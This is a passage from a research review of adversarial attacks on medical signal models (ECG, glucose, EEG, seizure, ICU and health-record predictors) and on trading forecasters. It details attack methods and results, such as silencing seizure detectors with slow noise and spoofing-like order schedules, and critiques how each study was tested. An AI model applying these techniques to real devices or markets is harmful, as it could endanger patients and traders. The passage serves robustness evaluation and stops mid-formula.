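SCAR, the attack in that paper, computes a single perturbation for all patients. It allows changes of up to 0.1 mV in the limb leads and one chest lead, and up to 0.2 mV in the other chest leads, which is 10 to 20 times the 2019 limit. A 0.2 mV change is clearly visible on a printed ECG, where it measures 2 millimetres. To make the perturbation look natural, the method keeps its frequencies below 15 cycles per second and smooths it over about 50 milliseconds. Jia and Liao compared SCAR with an older universal attack that had the same limits but smoothed its perturbation only at the end. They computed both perturbations on PTB-XL with one convolutional network and then tested them elsewhere.

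| Model under attack | Recordings | Smoothed at the end | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (source) | PTB-XL | 80.3% | 82.5% |
| Residual network | PTB-XL | 16.6% | 58.1% |
| Convolution–transformer hybrid | PTB-XL | 34.8% | 31.0% |
| Convolutional network | CPSC2018 | 25.3% | 29.2% |
| Convolutional network | Chapman-Shaoxing | 31.1% | 35.4% |

The percentages are fooling rates, which normally means the share of inputs whose label changes. Smoothing during the search helped a lot against the residual network but hardly at all elsewhere. SCAR changed the label about 80% of the time on its source model, but only about a third of the time in most other tests.

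In 90.2% of the successful attacks, the model reported a myocardial infarction (a heart attack). According to Jia and Liao, this happens because the perturbation raises the ST segment, the normally flat stretch between the tall spike and the T wave, as some real infarctions do. The success rate is hard to interpret because the change may be large enough to count as ST elevation. Cardiologists commonly treat a raised ST segment as significant from 0.1 mV in most leads and from 0.15 to 0.25 mV in two of the chest leads, depending on the patient's age and sex, and SCAR's limits are in the same range. If the altered trace does show ST elevation, the attacker has forged a sick patient's ECG, and even a perfect model would report an infarction. Han and colleagues guarded against this by asking clinicians whether the diagnosis had changed. Jia and Liao report that cardiologists found the changes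 plausible, but not how many cardiologists there were, how many traces they saw or how often they agreed.

There are also technical reasons to doubt that the changes would look real. The perturbation is the same for every patient, and the paper describes no step that aligns it with the patient's heartbeats, so it should fall on the ST segment in some beats and elsewhere in others. None of the limits requires the leads to stay consistent with each other, so the altered trace may break the rule that lead II equals lead I plus lead III.

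*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) takes a different approach to plausibility, using a model that detects weak pumping in children with congenital heart disease. Changing the raw voltages often produces waveforms no heart could make, so the method changes a compressed numerical version of the ECG instead. How realistic the altered ECG is depends on how well the compression captures the signals of real hearts.

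### Changing the order of the beats

An attacker may not need to alter the trace at all. Vashagh and Vashagh (2026), in *ConformalShift*, simulated an attack that leaves every voltage alone. Their target is a monitor that adds a safety net to a beat classifier. Instead of one answer, the monitor gives a list of labels that are still plausible, so that a doctor can see a dangerous beat even if the classifier's first choice was "normal". It keeps a label c on the list if

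1 − p_c ≤ q_c

where p_c is the probability the classifier gives to that label and q_c is a threshold. Doctors later confirm the true diagnosis, and the monitor adjusts the threshold. With the settings in the paper, a ventricular beat (an early beat from the lower chambers) whose label was missing from the list raises the ventricular threshold by 0.072, and one whose label was on the list lowers it by 0.008. The threshold at any moment therefore depends on the order in which the feedback has arrived.

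An attacker who can delay or reorder transmissions can change the threshold, because it depends on the order of earlier beats. In one example, the classifier gave a ventricular beat only a 9% chance of being ventricular, so the threshold had to be at least 0.906 to keep that label on the list. With the beats in their original order, the threshold was 0.959. After the attacker rearranged the preceding beats, it was 0.880 and the label was dropped. The difference of 0.079 is roughly what the monitor adds to the threshold after a single miss.

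The attack removed the ventricular label from 4 of 6 beats with one classifier and 6 of 10 with another, on recordings that Vashagh and Vashagh had not used to tune it. Random reordering within the same limits removed the label 4.4% of the time with the first classifier and 12% with the second. On a second collection, the attack worked on 5 of 15 beats with each classifier. These samples are tiny, and the 95% confidence interval for the 4 of 6 result runs from 30% to 90%.

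The set-up also favours the attacker. The search is told in advance which beat to hide, whereas on a live feed the attacker would have to hold back up to 24 beats until that beat arrived. Feedback comes after only two or four beats, and no doctor confirms diagnoses within seconds. The result is still a useful warning about test design, because this attack would count as no change under a perturbation budget in millivolts.

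### Foundation models

The newest ECG models are foundation models, which developers first train on very large collections of recordings, often without diagnoses, and then adapt to many separate tasks. In *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence*, Khan, Nayfeh and colleagues (2026) expect such models to run on devices like smartwatches and to pass their readings to a language model that writes reports and recommends what to do next. If the ECG model misreads a trace, the language model could then give the patient a fluent explanation based on that error.

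The benchmarks for these models measure qualities other than resistance to attack. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025) describes its coverage as generalisation, task diversity and representation quality. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (Filice, De Rose and colleagues, 2026) compares four families of foundation model on recordings from three continents, with samples from under 500 to over 5,000 recordings. It also examines how each model arranges patients and diagnoses internally, but it does not test any attacks. The gap extends beyond foundation models. The review *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning in Cardiology* finds that few cardiovascular studies test their models in adversarial settings.

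This omission is odd because foundation models could make an attacker's work easier. Filice and colleagues used openly available weights for all but one of the models they tested, and obtained the remaining set by request. Anyone attacking a product built on one of these models would already know its largest part in full, and a perturbation that worked on the shared part might work on every product that uses it. This is still an open question, which a benchmark could answer with fairly little effort.

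Some recent papers test robustness only against random or natural disturbances, which are a poor guide to how a model handles deliberate ones. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a model for clinical twelve-lead ECGs, adds random noise a fifth as large as the signal's standard deviation, makes the baseline drift, or blanks two leads. These are sensible checks for bad electrodes, because ordinary noise can make a model less accurate. In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) added real recordings of body movement and electrode noise, with roughly a third to a half of the ECG's amplitude, to traces from 2,678 people. A network trained on clean traces lost up to 0.18 of its F1 score on the noisy ones, while one trained on noisy traces lost less than 0.05 on clean ones.

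In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) test whether a diagnosis depends on which device made the recording, which is closer to the underlying weakness, though they simulate no attacker. They train two simple classifiers on a foundation model's output, one using data in which device and diagnosis are linked and one using data weighted to remove that link. Then they reweight the same test recordings to reverse the link. If the first classifier gets much worse and the second doesn't, the first was using the device as a clue.

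A classifier built on ECGFounder did this. ECGFounder had scored best in the comparison by Filice and colleagues, who also found its internal patterns among the least tied to any one dataset. A high score on a broad benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee that a model bases its diagnosis on the heart's signal rather than the recorder's. An attacker might also imitate a device's signature, which is faint and medically meaningless, although neither study tried this.

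### What a robustness test should report

A test report should first state the size of the change in millivolts for each lead, and whether it enters before the device's filters, after them or in the stored file. A single percentage at one size limit is not enough. In the SCAR tests, Jia and Liao varied the limit for most chest leads from 0.02 to 0.60 mV. Plotting results across such a range lets a hospital read off the risk from changes its own checks would miss. A test can also report the smallest change found that alters the model's answer for each patient. This is only an upper bound on the patient's true safety margin, because a better attack may find a smaller change.

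The report should define a successful attack and break down the results by diagnosis. It should list cases where the model classifies atrial fibrillation as normal separately, since this error can leave a patient untreated. Beside each result, it should give the error rates with no attack and under random changes of the same size and smoothness. Without their control trials, Ono and colleagues would have attributed to the attack a dozen mistakes that the classifier made on its own.

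The number of patients matters more than the number of beats or recordings. In one brain-wave dataset that Mussabayeva and colleagues used, 15,312 test trials came from four people, and treating the trials as independent would have made the confidence intervals 14 to 31 times too narrow. Beats from the same patient should never appear in both the training and the test data. Testing several models, each trained more than once, would show whether a weakness comes from the task or from one particular network.

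Experts who don't know which traces are altered should judge separately whether each trace looks like a genuine recording and what the diagnosis is. If their diagnosis changes along with the model's, the attacker has forged the signs of a disease and the model has made no mistake. Testers should report how many experts took part and how often they agreed, and should also run software checks, such as comparing the leads with each other.

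Finally, results from edited files, a simulated signal path and physical equipment belong in separate columns. The attack by Ono and colleagues lost most of its targeted success when it moved from the file to the electrode, so a success rate measured on edited files doesn't show how often an attack would work on the device.

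## Testing models for glucose, brain signals and intensive care

Like most of the ECG tests, the experiments on glucose readings, brain signals and hospital records altered stored data. Some made changes too small to see, while others replaced a normal reading with an alarming one. Such a replacement would also mislead a doctor, so it reveals little about the model.

### False glucose readings

In the glucose experiment by Elnawawy and colleagues, the attacker wants the system to recommend insulin to someone who doesn't need it. To do this, the attacker must make the model forecast high glucose when the wearer's glucose is normal or low. The model in the product the researchers had in mind is confidential, so they attacked a published one instead. It is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. It predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead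 from recent readings, meals, insulin doses and other records.

The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes in OhioT1DM, a public dataset with eight weeks of readings per person, taken about every five minutes. The researchers tested a separate model for each patient and one model trained on all six. Before the attack, the average error (root mean square) was about 18 mg/dL.

The attacker could change only the CGM readings but could read the patient's other data. A search program tried different false readings and ranked them by their effect on the model's error. False readings had to be between 125 and 499 mg/dL if the patient was fasting, or between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. The lower limits are the levels above which glucose counts as high in the paper. An attack succeeded if the model reported high glucose, and the success rate varied widely between patients.

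| True glucose | Situation | Least vulnerable patient | Most vulnerable patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

These altered readings are closer to falsified data than to small perturbations. A fasting reading of 60 mg/dL had to rise by at least 65 mg/dL, more than three times the model's average error. A simple rule that recommends insulin whenever a reading is above the threshold would fail on all of them. The low success rates are therefore more surprising than the high ones. For one patient with low glucose after a meal, the network output high glucose only 28% of the time, presumably because it also used unaltered information. The paper doesn't compare the search with a cruder forgery, such as a constant reading of 250 mg/dL, so it's unclear whether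 the attacker needed the search.

Elnawawy and colleagues suggested that some patients were harder to attack because their models had learned from a richer history. In a follow-up, *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on twelve patients. Their results point to a different explanation, because the less vulnerable patients tended to have a larger share of normal readings in their genuine data. Only three patients were less vulnerable, so the pattern is tentative. *ROAST* is mainly about detecting false readings, but it also includes gradient attacks that change each glucose value by at most 20 mg/dL. That limit is close to the forecaster's ordinary error, so these attacks are a much better test of the model's own fragility.

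### Typing with brain signals

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Brain-computer spellers use these recordings to let people with severe paralysis type without moving. In *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (2020), Zhang, Wu and colleagues attacked two common speller designs.

In a P300 speller, the user looks at one character in a six-by-six grid while the rows and columns flash in turn. About 250 to 500 milliseconds after the row or column containing that character flashes, the brain produces a small rise in voltage. The software picks the row and column with the strongest responses. With 15 flashes of each row and column, typing one character takes 31.5 seconds. In a flicker speller, all 40 characters flicker at once, each at its own frequency between 8 and 15.8 cycles per second. The user's EEG contains a rhythm at the frequency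 of the character they are looking at.

For each character, the researchers computed one fixed perturbation from training recordings and added it to new ones. The P300 speller then typed the attacker's character more than 90% of the time on average, whatever the user intended. The perturbation had less than a hundredth of the signal's power and was barely visible on a plot. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model was fragile, because the attack left nearly all of the user's signal in place. The model was a standard set of filters followed by logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, rather than a deep network. The main test used recordings from only two people, but the attack also worked on those from eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes progressive paralysis.

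The attack on the flicker speller succeeded 70% to 100% of the time for six of eight people, and less often for the other two. The researchers chose these eight from 35 because the speller worked best for them, so the rates may differ for typical users.

The perturbation needed a different pattern for each electrode, and worked best if the attacker knew exactly when the recording started. Wu and colleagues describe two later attacks that avoid both requirements:

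- Bian and colleagues added a square wave at the flicker frequency of the character they wanted, which worked almost every time regardless of timing. This is a forged brain response, since the speller's task is to find the strongest rhythm and the attacker supplies one.
- Meng and colleagues planted a backdoor, using narrow, regular pulses as the trigger.

Wu and colleagues also cite research in which a Bluetooth interception tool altered data from a consumer EEG headset, which suggests one way to make such changes.

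### Attacking a private model through a public one

There is now evidence that an attack on a public EEG foundation model can also work on private products built from it, though this is still an open question for ECGs. In *SW-ProxyCE*, Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) studied an attacker who has a public encoder, the part of a model that turns a recording into a list of features, and a small set of labelled recordings for the same task. The attacker can't inspect or query the private model.

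The attacker runs the labelled recordings through the encoder and averages the features for each class. These averages stand in for the private model's final step. Features can vary a lot between recordings with the same label, so the attacker rescales them to keep the most variable ones from dominating when a recording is compared with the averages. The attacker then computes a one-step gradient perturbation that makes a new recording less similar to the average for its true class and more similar to the others.

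In tests with four public encoders and three EEG tasks, the perturbations also worked against private models, whether the developer had trained only a new final layer or retrained the whole model. Attacks that pushed the features away from their original values without using class labels were less effective. Keeping a product's parameters secret therefore gives limited protection if its encoder is public. The attacker still needs to know the recording's correct label and to edit the recording digitally before the model processes it.

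### Missed seizures and false alarms

Seizure detectors make many mistakes even without an attack. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) cites a challenge in which the best of 28 programs reached an F1 score of only 0.32 on unseen hospital recordings. Mohammadi and Zarei tested four detectors on three public collections, using only recordings the detectors had not trained on. On recordings from Temple University Hospital, the best detector found 64% of the seizures and raised about 11 false alarms a day.

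The attack changed each channel by 1%, 5% or 10% of its standard deviation in a single gradient-sign step, either to trigger a seizure alarm or to suppress one. At 5%, suppression cut the share of seizures found by EEGNet, a small network, from 58% to 2%. When the attack tried to trigger alarms, SeizureTransformer, a larger network, raised up to 14.5 times as many false alarms, or roughly 240 a day. The attack could also delay the alarms it failed to suppress, with SeizureTransformer's median delay rising from 9 to 71 seconds.

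At 10% of the signal's size, white noise lowered EEGNet's F1 score by only 0.02, while the deliberate change lowered it by 0.57. The comparison isn't exact, because the noise entered before the detector's filters and the attack after them. The attack also ignores the overlap between EEGNet's four-second windows, so it can change the same moment in up to four conflicting ways. Both simplifications make the attack easier than a real one. But an attack with more steps would probably do more damage.

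An ordinary fault was about as harmful. Mohammadi and Zarei added slow noise of up to 200 microvolts, like that from a drying electrode. The share of seizures found fell from 57% to 6% for SeizureTransformer and from 58% to 3% for EEGNet. Both detectors divide each channel by its standard deviation over the recording. The noise increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the brain signal by a factor of

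g = 1 / √(1 + σₙ² / σₛ²)

where σₛ is the standard deviation of the EEG and σₙ that of the noise. If the noise is three times as large as the EEG, the EEG reaches the network at 32% of its usual size. Filters remove most of the noise but don't undo the shrinkage. False alarms also fell to 4% of their usual rate, so staff would see a quiet monitor and have no reason to suspect a fault. An attacker who could add a large, slow voltage could silence these detectors without knowing anything about their parameters.

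Mohammadi and Zarei also checked whether the two networks became less confident under attack. They ran each network five times with random parts switched off and measured how often the runs agreed. Overall confidence barely changed, but only 1% to 11% of the runs repeated the false alarms created by the stronger attacks, compared with at least 76% for ordinary false alarms. This difference could help identify attacks, although these attacks were not designed to evade such a check.

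Tiwari compared ECG and EEG models in *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, a 2026 master's thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington, and also found that slow changes, between 0 and 5 cycles per second, reduced accuracy most for both signals. Protecting the band from 5 to 20 cycles per second, which carries much of the QRS complex, made the ECG models significantly more robust. The EEG models remained highly sensitive to slow changes even under strict frequency limits. Filters are unlikely to solve this because many, including the one applied to the competition ECG files, keep most of the slow band. Tiwari also found that rare classes were easier to attack, which is a concern in seizure monitoring because seizures are usually the rare class.

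### Vital signs and laboratory results

Intensive-care models often combine vital signs, which bedside monitors measure continuously, with laboratory results, which arrive less often. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, trained a recurrent network to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They used 37,559 records from the public MIMIC-III collection. Each record held 6 vital signs and 13 laboratory values for 48 hours, or 912 entries. The model ranked patients well, with an area under the curve of 0.91, but only 41% of the patients it predicted would die did die.

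The researchers wanted to find the measurements where a small error could change the prediction, so that staff could take extra care with them. They therefore designed an attack that changes as few entries as possible. It looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

max(s_original − s_wrong, 0) + λ · Σ|x′ − x|

The first term is the amount by which the model's score for its original answer exceeds its score for the wrong answer, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The second term is the total size of the changes, weighted by λ. Raising λ shifts the attack from many small changes spread across the record to a few big ones.

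The attack changed the prediction to death for more than half of the patients whose survival the model had correctly predicted. It did this by altering 3% of each patient's entries, or about 27, and no entry changed by more than 15% of its measurement's range in the data. Changing a prediction from death to survival was harder.

The measurements most sensitive to the attack were sodium, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate in the blood for false predictions of death, and creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys remove), sodium and lactate for false predictions of survival. Vital signs generally mattered less. Of the 19 measurements, heart rate ranked 7th for false predictions of death and 15th for false predictions of survival, while temperature ranked 18th and 19th. The attack mostly changed measurements from recent hours, though it often altered sodium, breathing rate and oxygen saturation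 earlier in the record.

Each measurement's rank depends on the largest change the attack made to it in any patient, multiplied by the share of patients in whom the attack changed it. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that a small error is enough to change the prediction. Creatinine scored 1.95 for false survival, three times the highest score for false death, even though false survival was harder to produce. The score is probably high partly because the attack needed larger changes to produce false survival.

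The 3% figure is also hard to relate to a real attack. Laboratories don't usually measure sodium every hour, and the researchers filled each gap with an average of the patient's other values. The attack could therefore alter the sodium value for a single hour when nobody had measured it. Someone who changed a real result in the laboratory's system would alter several entries at once, because the averages based on that result would change too.

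*ROAST* brings this kind of test closer to bedside alarms by including a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as well as a mortality model. In the main black-box attack, the researchers set false heart rates for the sepsis model at 120 to 140 beats a minute. Simple sepsis screening rules already treat rates that high as a warning sign, so they could raise suspicion without any machine learning. For the mortality model, the researchers set false pacemaker rates at 150 to 200. The highest rate in the data was 130, so a simple range check would catch all the false values.

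### Diagnoses and prescriptions

Other risk models read a patient's history as a list of diagnosis and drug codes. An attacker can't change a code slightly, so each change adds, removes or replaces an entire entry. *MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) presented the first black-box attack on models that predict health risks from such records. In tests on three models and several real datasets, it had the highest average success rate of the methods compared. In some cases it beat an attack that had access to the model's parameters.

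*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacked four models that predict how soon a patient will develop acute kidney injury. The data covered 77,809 patients, with an average of 66 codes each. Each model was scored on the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that it ranks in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5. The attack reduced the four scores from between 0.62 and 0.71 to between 0.06 and 0.08, which means the models ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order.

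An attacker would struggle to achieve this in a hospital. The method edits the data of the whole group one patient at a time, taking about 18 seconds each, or nearly 18 hours for the 3,549 patients in the test. It also sorts the patients who developed kidney injury by when it happened, which an attacker wouldn't know in advance. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that a doctor's early judgement could replace this information, but that would be less accurate.

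The comparison with random edits is also puzzling. Truly random edits should move a score towards 0.5, but the "random" attack lowered one model's score from 0.65 to 0.33. The attack probably kept some of the main attack's direction. If so, the comparison underestimates how much the full method adds.

Some of the edits would also change what the correct forecast is. The method most often added a diagnosis of heart attack, which appeared in 12.4% of attacks. The paper cites evidence that people who have had a heart attack are 2.6 times as likely to develop acute kidney injury, so a good model should raise its estimate of that risk when it receives the diagnosis. The method limits its edits with a similarity score computed by another neural network, but a record can pass that check and still describe a sicker patient.

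### Comparing the signals

The table includes two ECG experiments described earlier, the smooth attack by Han and colleagues and the electrode test by Ono and colleagues.

| Target | What the attacker alters | Size of change | Model and data | Result | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG rhythm | Voltages | Up to 0.01 mV | 13-layer network; about 850 test recordings | 74% of correct diagnoses changed | Stored data |
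| ECG beats | Live electrical signal | 19% or 40% of a beat's height | Single-beat classifier; one volunteer | About 3 to 5 extra target beats from 40 injections | Research hardware |
| Glucose forecast | CGM readings | Replaced with 125–499 or 180–499 mg/dL | Recurrent network; 6 patients | 28% to 100%, depending on patient and situation | Stored data |
| P300 speller | EEG voltages | Under 1/100 of the signal's power | Filters and logistic regression; 2 people | Over 90% typed the attacker's character | Stored data |
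| Flicker speller | EEG voltages | About 1/300 of the signal's power | Frequency matching; 8 people | 70% to 100% for 6 of 8 people | Stored data |
| Seizure detector | Filtered EEG voltages | 5% of standard deviation | EEGNet; 43 patients | Seizures found fell from 58% to 2% | Stored data |
| Death in hospital | Vital signs and laboratory values | 3% of entries, by up to 15% of their range | Recurrent network; MIMIC-III | Over half changed from survival to death | Stored data |
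| Kidney injury | Diagnosis and drug codes | Similarity score of at least 0.90 | Four models; 3,549 test patients | Concordance fell from 0.62–0.71 to 0.06–0.08 | Stored data |

None of these experiments attacked a product in use. The results can't be used to rank the signals by risk, because each study defines success differently and some attackers have far more freedom than others. The speller and seizure tests give the clearest evidence that models are fragile, since they used small changes and compared them with random noise. In the glucose and kidney-injury tests, much of the effect could come from convincing false data. A developer could check this by giving the same altered input to a simple clinical rule.

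## Testing models that read prices and order books

A heart trace already has a correct diagnosis when a model reads it, but a price forecast becomes right or wrong only when the forecast period ends, and by then an attacker's own orders may have changed the price. Most published attacks on trading models avoid these difficulties by replaying old market data, so their results depend heavily on what each simulation allows the attacker to know. In the two main experiments, both published in 2021, one attacker places orders and the other alters the price feed.

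### An average that small orders can move

The models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked read one number from each snapshot of the order book, the size-weighted average (SWA) of the ten best buying and ten best selling prices:

SWA = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ sᵢ

where pᵢ is a price, sᵢ is the number of shares at that price, and the sums cover all 20 prices.

Suppose a very small book holds 500 shares to buy at $9.00 and 500 to sell at $9.02. The average is $9.0100. An attacker then adds an order to buy 100 shares at $9.00, and the average becomes

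(600 × 9.00 + 500 × 9.02) / 1,100 ≈ $9.0091

The order ties up $900 and moves the average by about a hundredth of one percent. Nobody has traded, and the best buying and selling prices haven't changed. The extra demand lowers the average because it gives more weight to the lower price. Traders who use a weighted price often reverse the weights, so that extra demand raises it.

The researchers used Nasdaq records for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. Each input was 60 seconds of the average at 100 values per second, or 6,000 numbers. For each stock, they trained a linear model, a multilayer perceptron (a plain layered network) and an LSTM (a recurrent network) to predict whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. They trained on the first hour of trading on 16 days and tested on the first hour of four later days.

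The models were right 34% to 37% of the time, only slightly better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. Goldblum and colleagues point out that even profitable models typically beat simple baselines by only a few percentage points, so a small edge is not unrealistic, but some of these models may not have had one. The 10,000 test inputs for each stock came from four hours of trading, so they overlap heavily. Four hours contain only 1,440 separate ten-second outcomes, which would give a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points instead of the 0.5 in the paper.

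### What the orders did

The simulated attacker could add whole shares at any of the 20 prices already in the book. Each order stayed in later snapshots until a trade occurred at its price, when the simulation treated the order as filled. The attack calculated the gradient back through the average to the number of shares at each price, and used it to increase the orders in small steps. It stopped when the model gave a wrong answer or the orders required more than $100,000 in capital.

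| Stock | Model | Accuracy before | Change with random orders (points) | Change with chosen orders (points) | Average capital for a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | −0.3 | −18.0 | $26,808 |
| Ford | Perceptron | 36.6% | −3.4 | −29.3 | $24,055 |
| Ford | LSTM | 36.4% | −0.9 | −14.6 | $10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | −1.4 | −16.9 | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Perceptron | 36.9% | −3.2 | −27.0 | $23,853 |
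| General Electric | LSTM | 35.7% | −2.6 | −15.1 | $12,580 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | +3.3 | −5.2 | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Perceptron | 35.7% | −1.3 | −8.1 | $49,556 |
| Nvidia | LSTM | 37.1% | −1.2 | −1.6 | $5,327 |

Adversarial orders worth about $24,000, or 0.4% of the shares on the book, lowered the accuracy of the perceptron for Ford by 29 points. Random orders worth more than $2 million lowered it by only 3.4 points.

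That comparison is weaker than it looks, because reducing the perceptron to pure guesswork would have lowered its accuracy by only 3.2 points, to 33.3%. A loss of 3.4 points is therefore consistent with complete failure. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the models are robust to noise, but accuracy can't show this when it starts so close to guessing. Counting how many predictions changed would have been a better test. The chosen orders pushed the perceptron's accuracy down to about 7%, far below guessing, and random orders can't do that.

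The attack lowered accuracy by 29 points only because the attacker knew which way the average was about to move. It took each correct prediction and searched for orders that would make it wrong. Most of the correct predictions were lucky, and the attack reversed those too. A live attacker, who doesn't know the future, can't tell which predictions are lucky and would turn some wrong ones into right ones. The 29-point drop therefore measures how sensitive the model is, and a live attacker should expect a much smaller drop.

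The Nvidia models lost between 1.6 and 8.1 points. Nvidia shares cost about $180 at the time, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded at roughly a fifth of Ford's volume. Each added share therefore moved the average by a larger step, which made fine adjustments difficult. Goldblum and colleagues write that they could barely impair these models, which seems slightly overstated for the perceptron. They suspect that expensive, thinly traded stocks are generally harder to attack, but Nvidia is their only example.

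The LSTM lost less accuracy than the perceptron on every stock, but the researchers suspected that this reflected gradient masking rather than greater robustness. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are little help in finding the perturbations that would fool it, so a gradient attack fails even though the model is still vulnerable.

### Orders prepared in advance

Goldblum and colleagues call this first scenario "entirely unrealistic". The attacker sees the whole minute before placing the first order, knows the right answer and has the victim's parameters. In their second attack, the attacker has none of these advantages. They used past data to compute one fixed schedule of orders, which set how many shares to add, when, and how far from the best price. They designed the schedule to make the model give one particular prediction, such as a fall, and tested it on new Ford data.

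They counted a success when the model had originally given a correct answer other than the target and then switched to the target. Schedules computed on the linear model and the perceptron had these success rates:

| Model under attack | Schedule from the linear model | Schedule from the perceptron |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Perceptron | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The LSTM was the easiest to fool, although neither schedule was generated using an LSTM. This supports the suspicion of gradient masking, and it means a firm shouldn't choose a model just because one gradient attack failed on it.

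The orders made up about 1% of the shares on the book. Larger orders helped only a little. In one test with 341 eligible inputs, a schedule worth 0.9% of the book succeeded 123 times and one worth 3.8% succeeded 157 times. Every schedule in the table failed more often than it succeeded. The researchers give no success rate for random orders here, so it's hard to say how much of the 9.5% was due to chance.

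The schedules were easy to interpret. To produce a predicted fall, the search placed orders on the sell side of the book, then the buy side, then the sell side again. This is a form of spoofing, though the search was not instructed to imitate it. The paper explains the pattern in one place as false downward momentum and in another as a cue that the price is about to return to its average. The second explanation fits better because extra sell orders raise this particular average. The minute therefore ends on a rise, and a model that has learned that rises tend to reverse would predict a fall.

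### One false pattern in the price feed

In an experiment by Nehemya and colleagues, the attacker alters the price feed, so no order can execute by accident. The researchers used one-minute records of S&P 500 stocks from September 2017 to February 2018. Each input covered 25 minutes, and three networks of different designs predicted whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. The researchers used 120 inputs from three days in early January to find one fixed pattern of price changes that would make a model predict an increase. They then added this pattern to inputs from the following six weeks.

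With the pattern added, the models predicted an increase for more than 92% of inputs, on average across five stocks. The pattern changed the closing price by only about 0.02%. Random changes of the same size moved the share of predicted increases by no more than 2%.

Each test set held equal numbers of rises and falls, and the published figures imply that the models predicted "increase" for about half of the unaltered inputs. The attack therefore raised that share from about 50% to 92%. In a comparison of 15 stocks, random changes altered 16% to 18% of the predictions, but roughly as many switched to "increase" as away from it, so the share hardly moved. The deliberate pattern altered 40% to 44%, nearly all of them towards "increase". These percentages must be the share of predictions that changed. The paper describes them as the share of inputs misclassified, but the models already misclassified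 about a third of the unaltered inputs.

A change of 0.02% can affect these models because they depend mostly on how the price moves and hardly at all on its level. The software first reduces each input to 17 numbers, 15 of which measure price movements (recent returns, trends and variability). A stock that typically moves 1% in a day moves only about 0.05% in a typical minute, since a trading day has 390 minutes and 1% ÷ √390 ≈ 0.05%. The false pattern is about half that size, which may be why even random changes altered one prediction in six. Nehemya and colleagues compared their pattern only with random changes. A plain upward tilt of the same size would have been a useful comparison, since it would also mislead any simple rule that follows recent trends.

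Timing is a bigger problem for a live attack. The tests added the full 25-minute pattern to each input separately. On a live feed, the model's window moves forward every minute, and the attacker can't change prices that the trader has already received. A minute later, the window holds the same pattern shifted by one place. The researchers report no test of shifted patterns, so the 92% may hold only when the pattern and the window line up. The order schedules in the other experiment have the same weakness.

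The pattern's success rate also generally declined from week to week and was lowest for 2 to 8 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times. A pattern computed in a calm market was less effective at producing predictions of a rise when the market was falling.

Patterns made for one network worked on the other two 93% to 95% of the time in tests with IBM and Apple shares. Nehemya and colleagues think this is because all three networks used the same preprocessing code. The networks also trained on the same data. The result is a good reason to worry about traders who download the same open-source software, but it is weak evidence that the patterns would work against a firm that uses its own data and calculations.

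The networks may also be unusual. They predicted the direction correctly 66% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Goldblum and colleagues consider an edge of only a few points typical of profitable models, so the prediction task may have been easier than the one traders face.

### Forecasts that come as a range

Some models produce a range of possible future prices instead of a single answer. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked a network that reads 241 daily prices and simulates thousands of possible paths for the next ten days. Averaging the paths gives an expected return.

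The random draws make it hard to compute a gradient, because each simulated price depends partly on chance. The researchers solved this by writing each price as

y = μ + η · σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation that the network predicts for that day, and η is a random number from a standard bell curve. They drew the values of η first and held them fixed. An attacker can then calculate how each path would shift if an input price changed, and average the result over all the paths.

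The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared relative changes in each price. An attack of size 0.016 could change one price by 1.6%, ten prices by 0.51% each or all 241 by about 0.1% each. In tests on S&P 500 data from the 1990s, an attack of this size was enough to make a simple trading strategy lose money. The strategy bought the stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against those with the lowest.

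The attacker also knew each stock's true return over the next ten days, and used it to work out which forecasts to raise and which to lower so that the best and worst stocks would swap places. The attacker could also alter the price history of every stock in the test.

The experiment by Dang-Nhu and colleagues doesn't match the threat they describe, which is a trader who moves prices by buying and selling. That trader would have to start trading almost a year before the forecast, and the trades would also affect later prices, which the experiment leaves unchanged. The experiment is closer to tampering with a database of past prices, which a trader using the database could catch by comparing it with another copy.

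### Bending the trend

An attacker may care more about the direction of a forecast than its accuracy. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate research project, directly attacked the slope of forecasts made by N-HiTS, a network that forecasts at several time scales and adds up the results. The network trained on 360 stocks and used 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20. The project then averaged overlapping forecasts day by day to produce a 200-day line for each test stock.

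One version of the attack minimised

loss = c · e^(−t·d·m)

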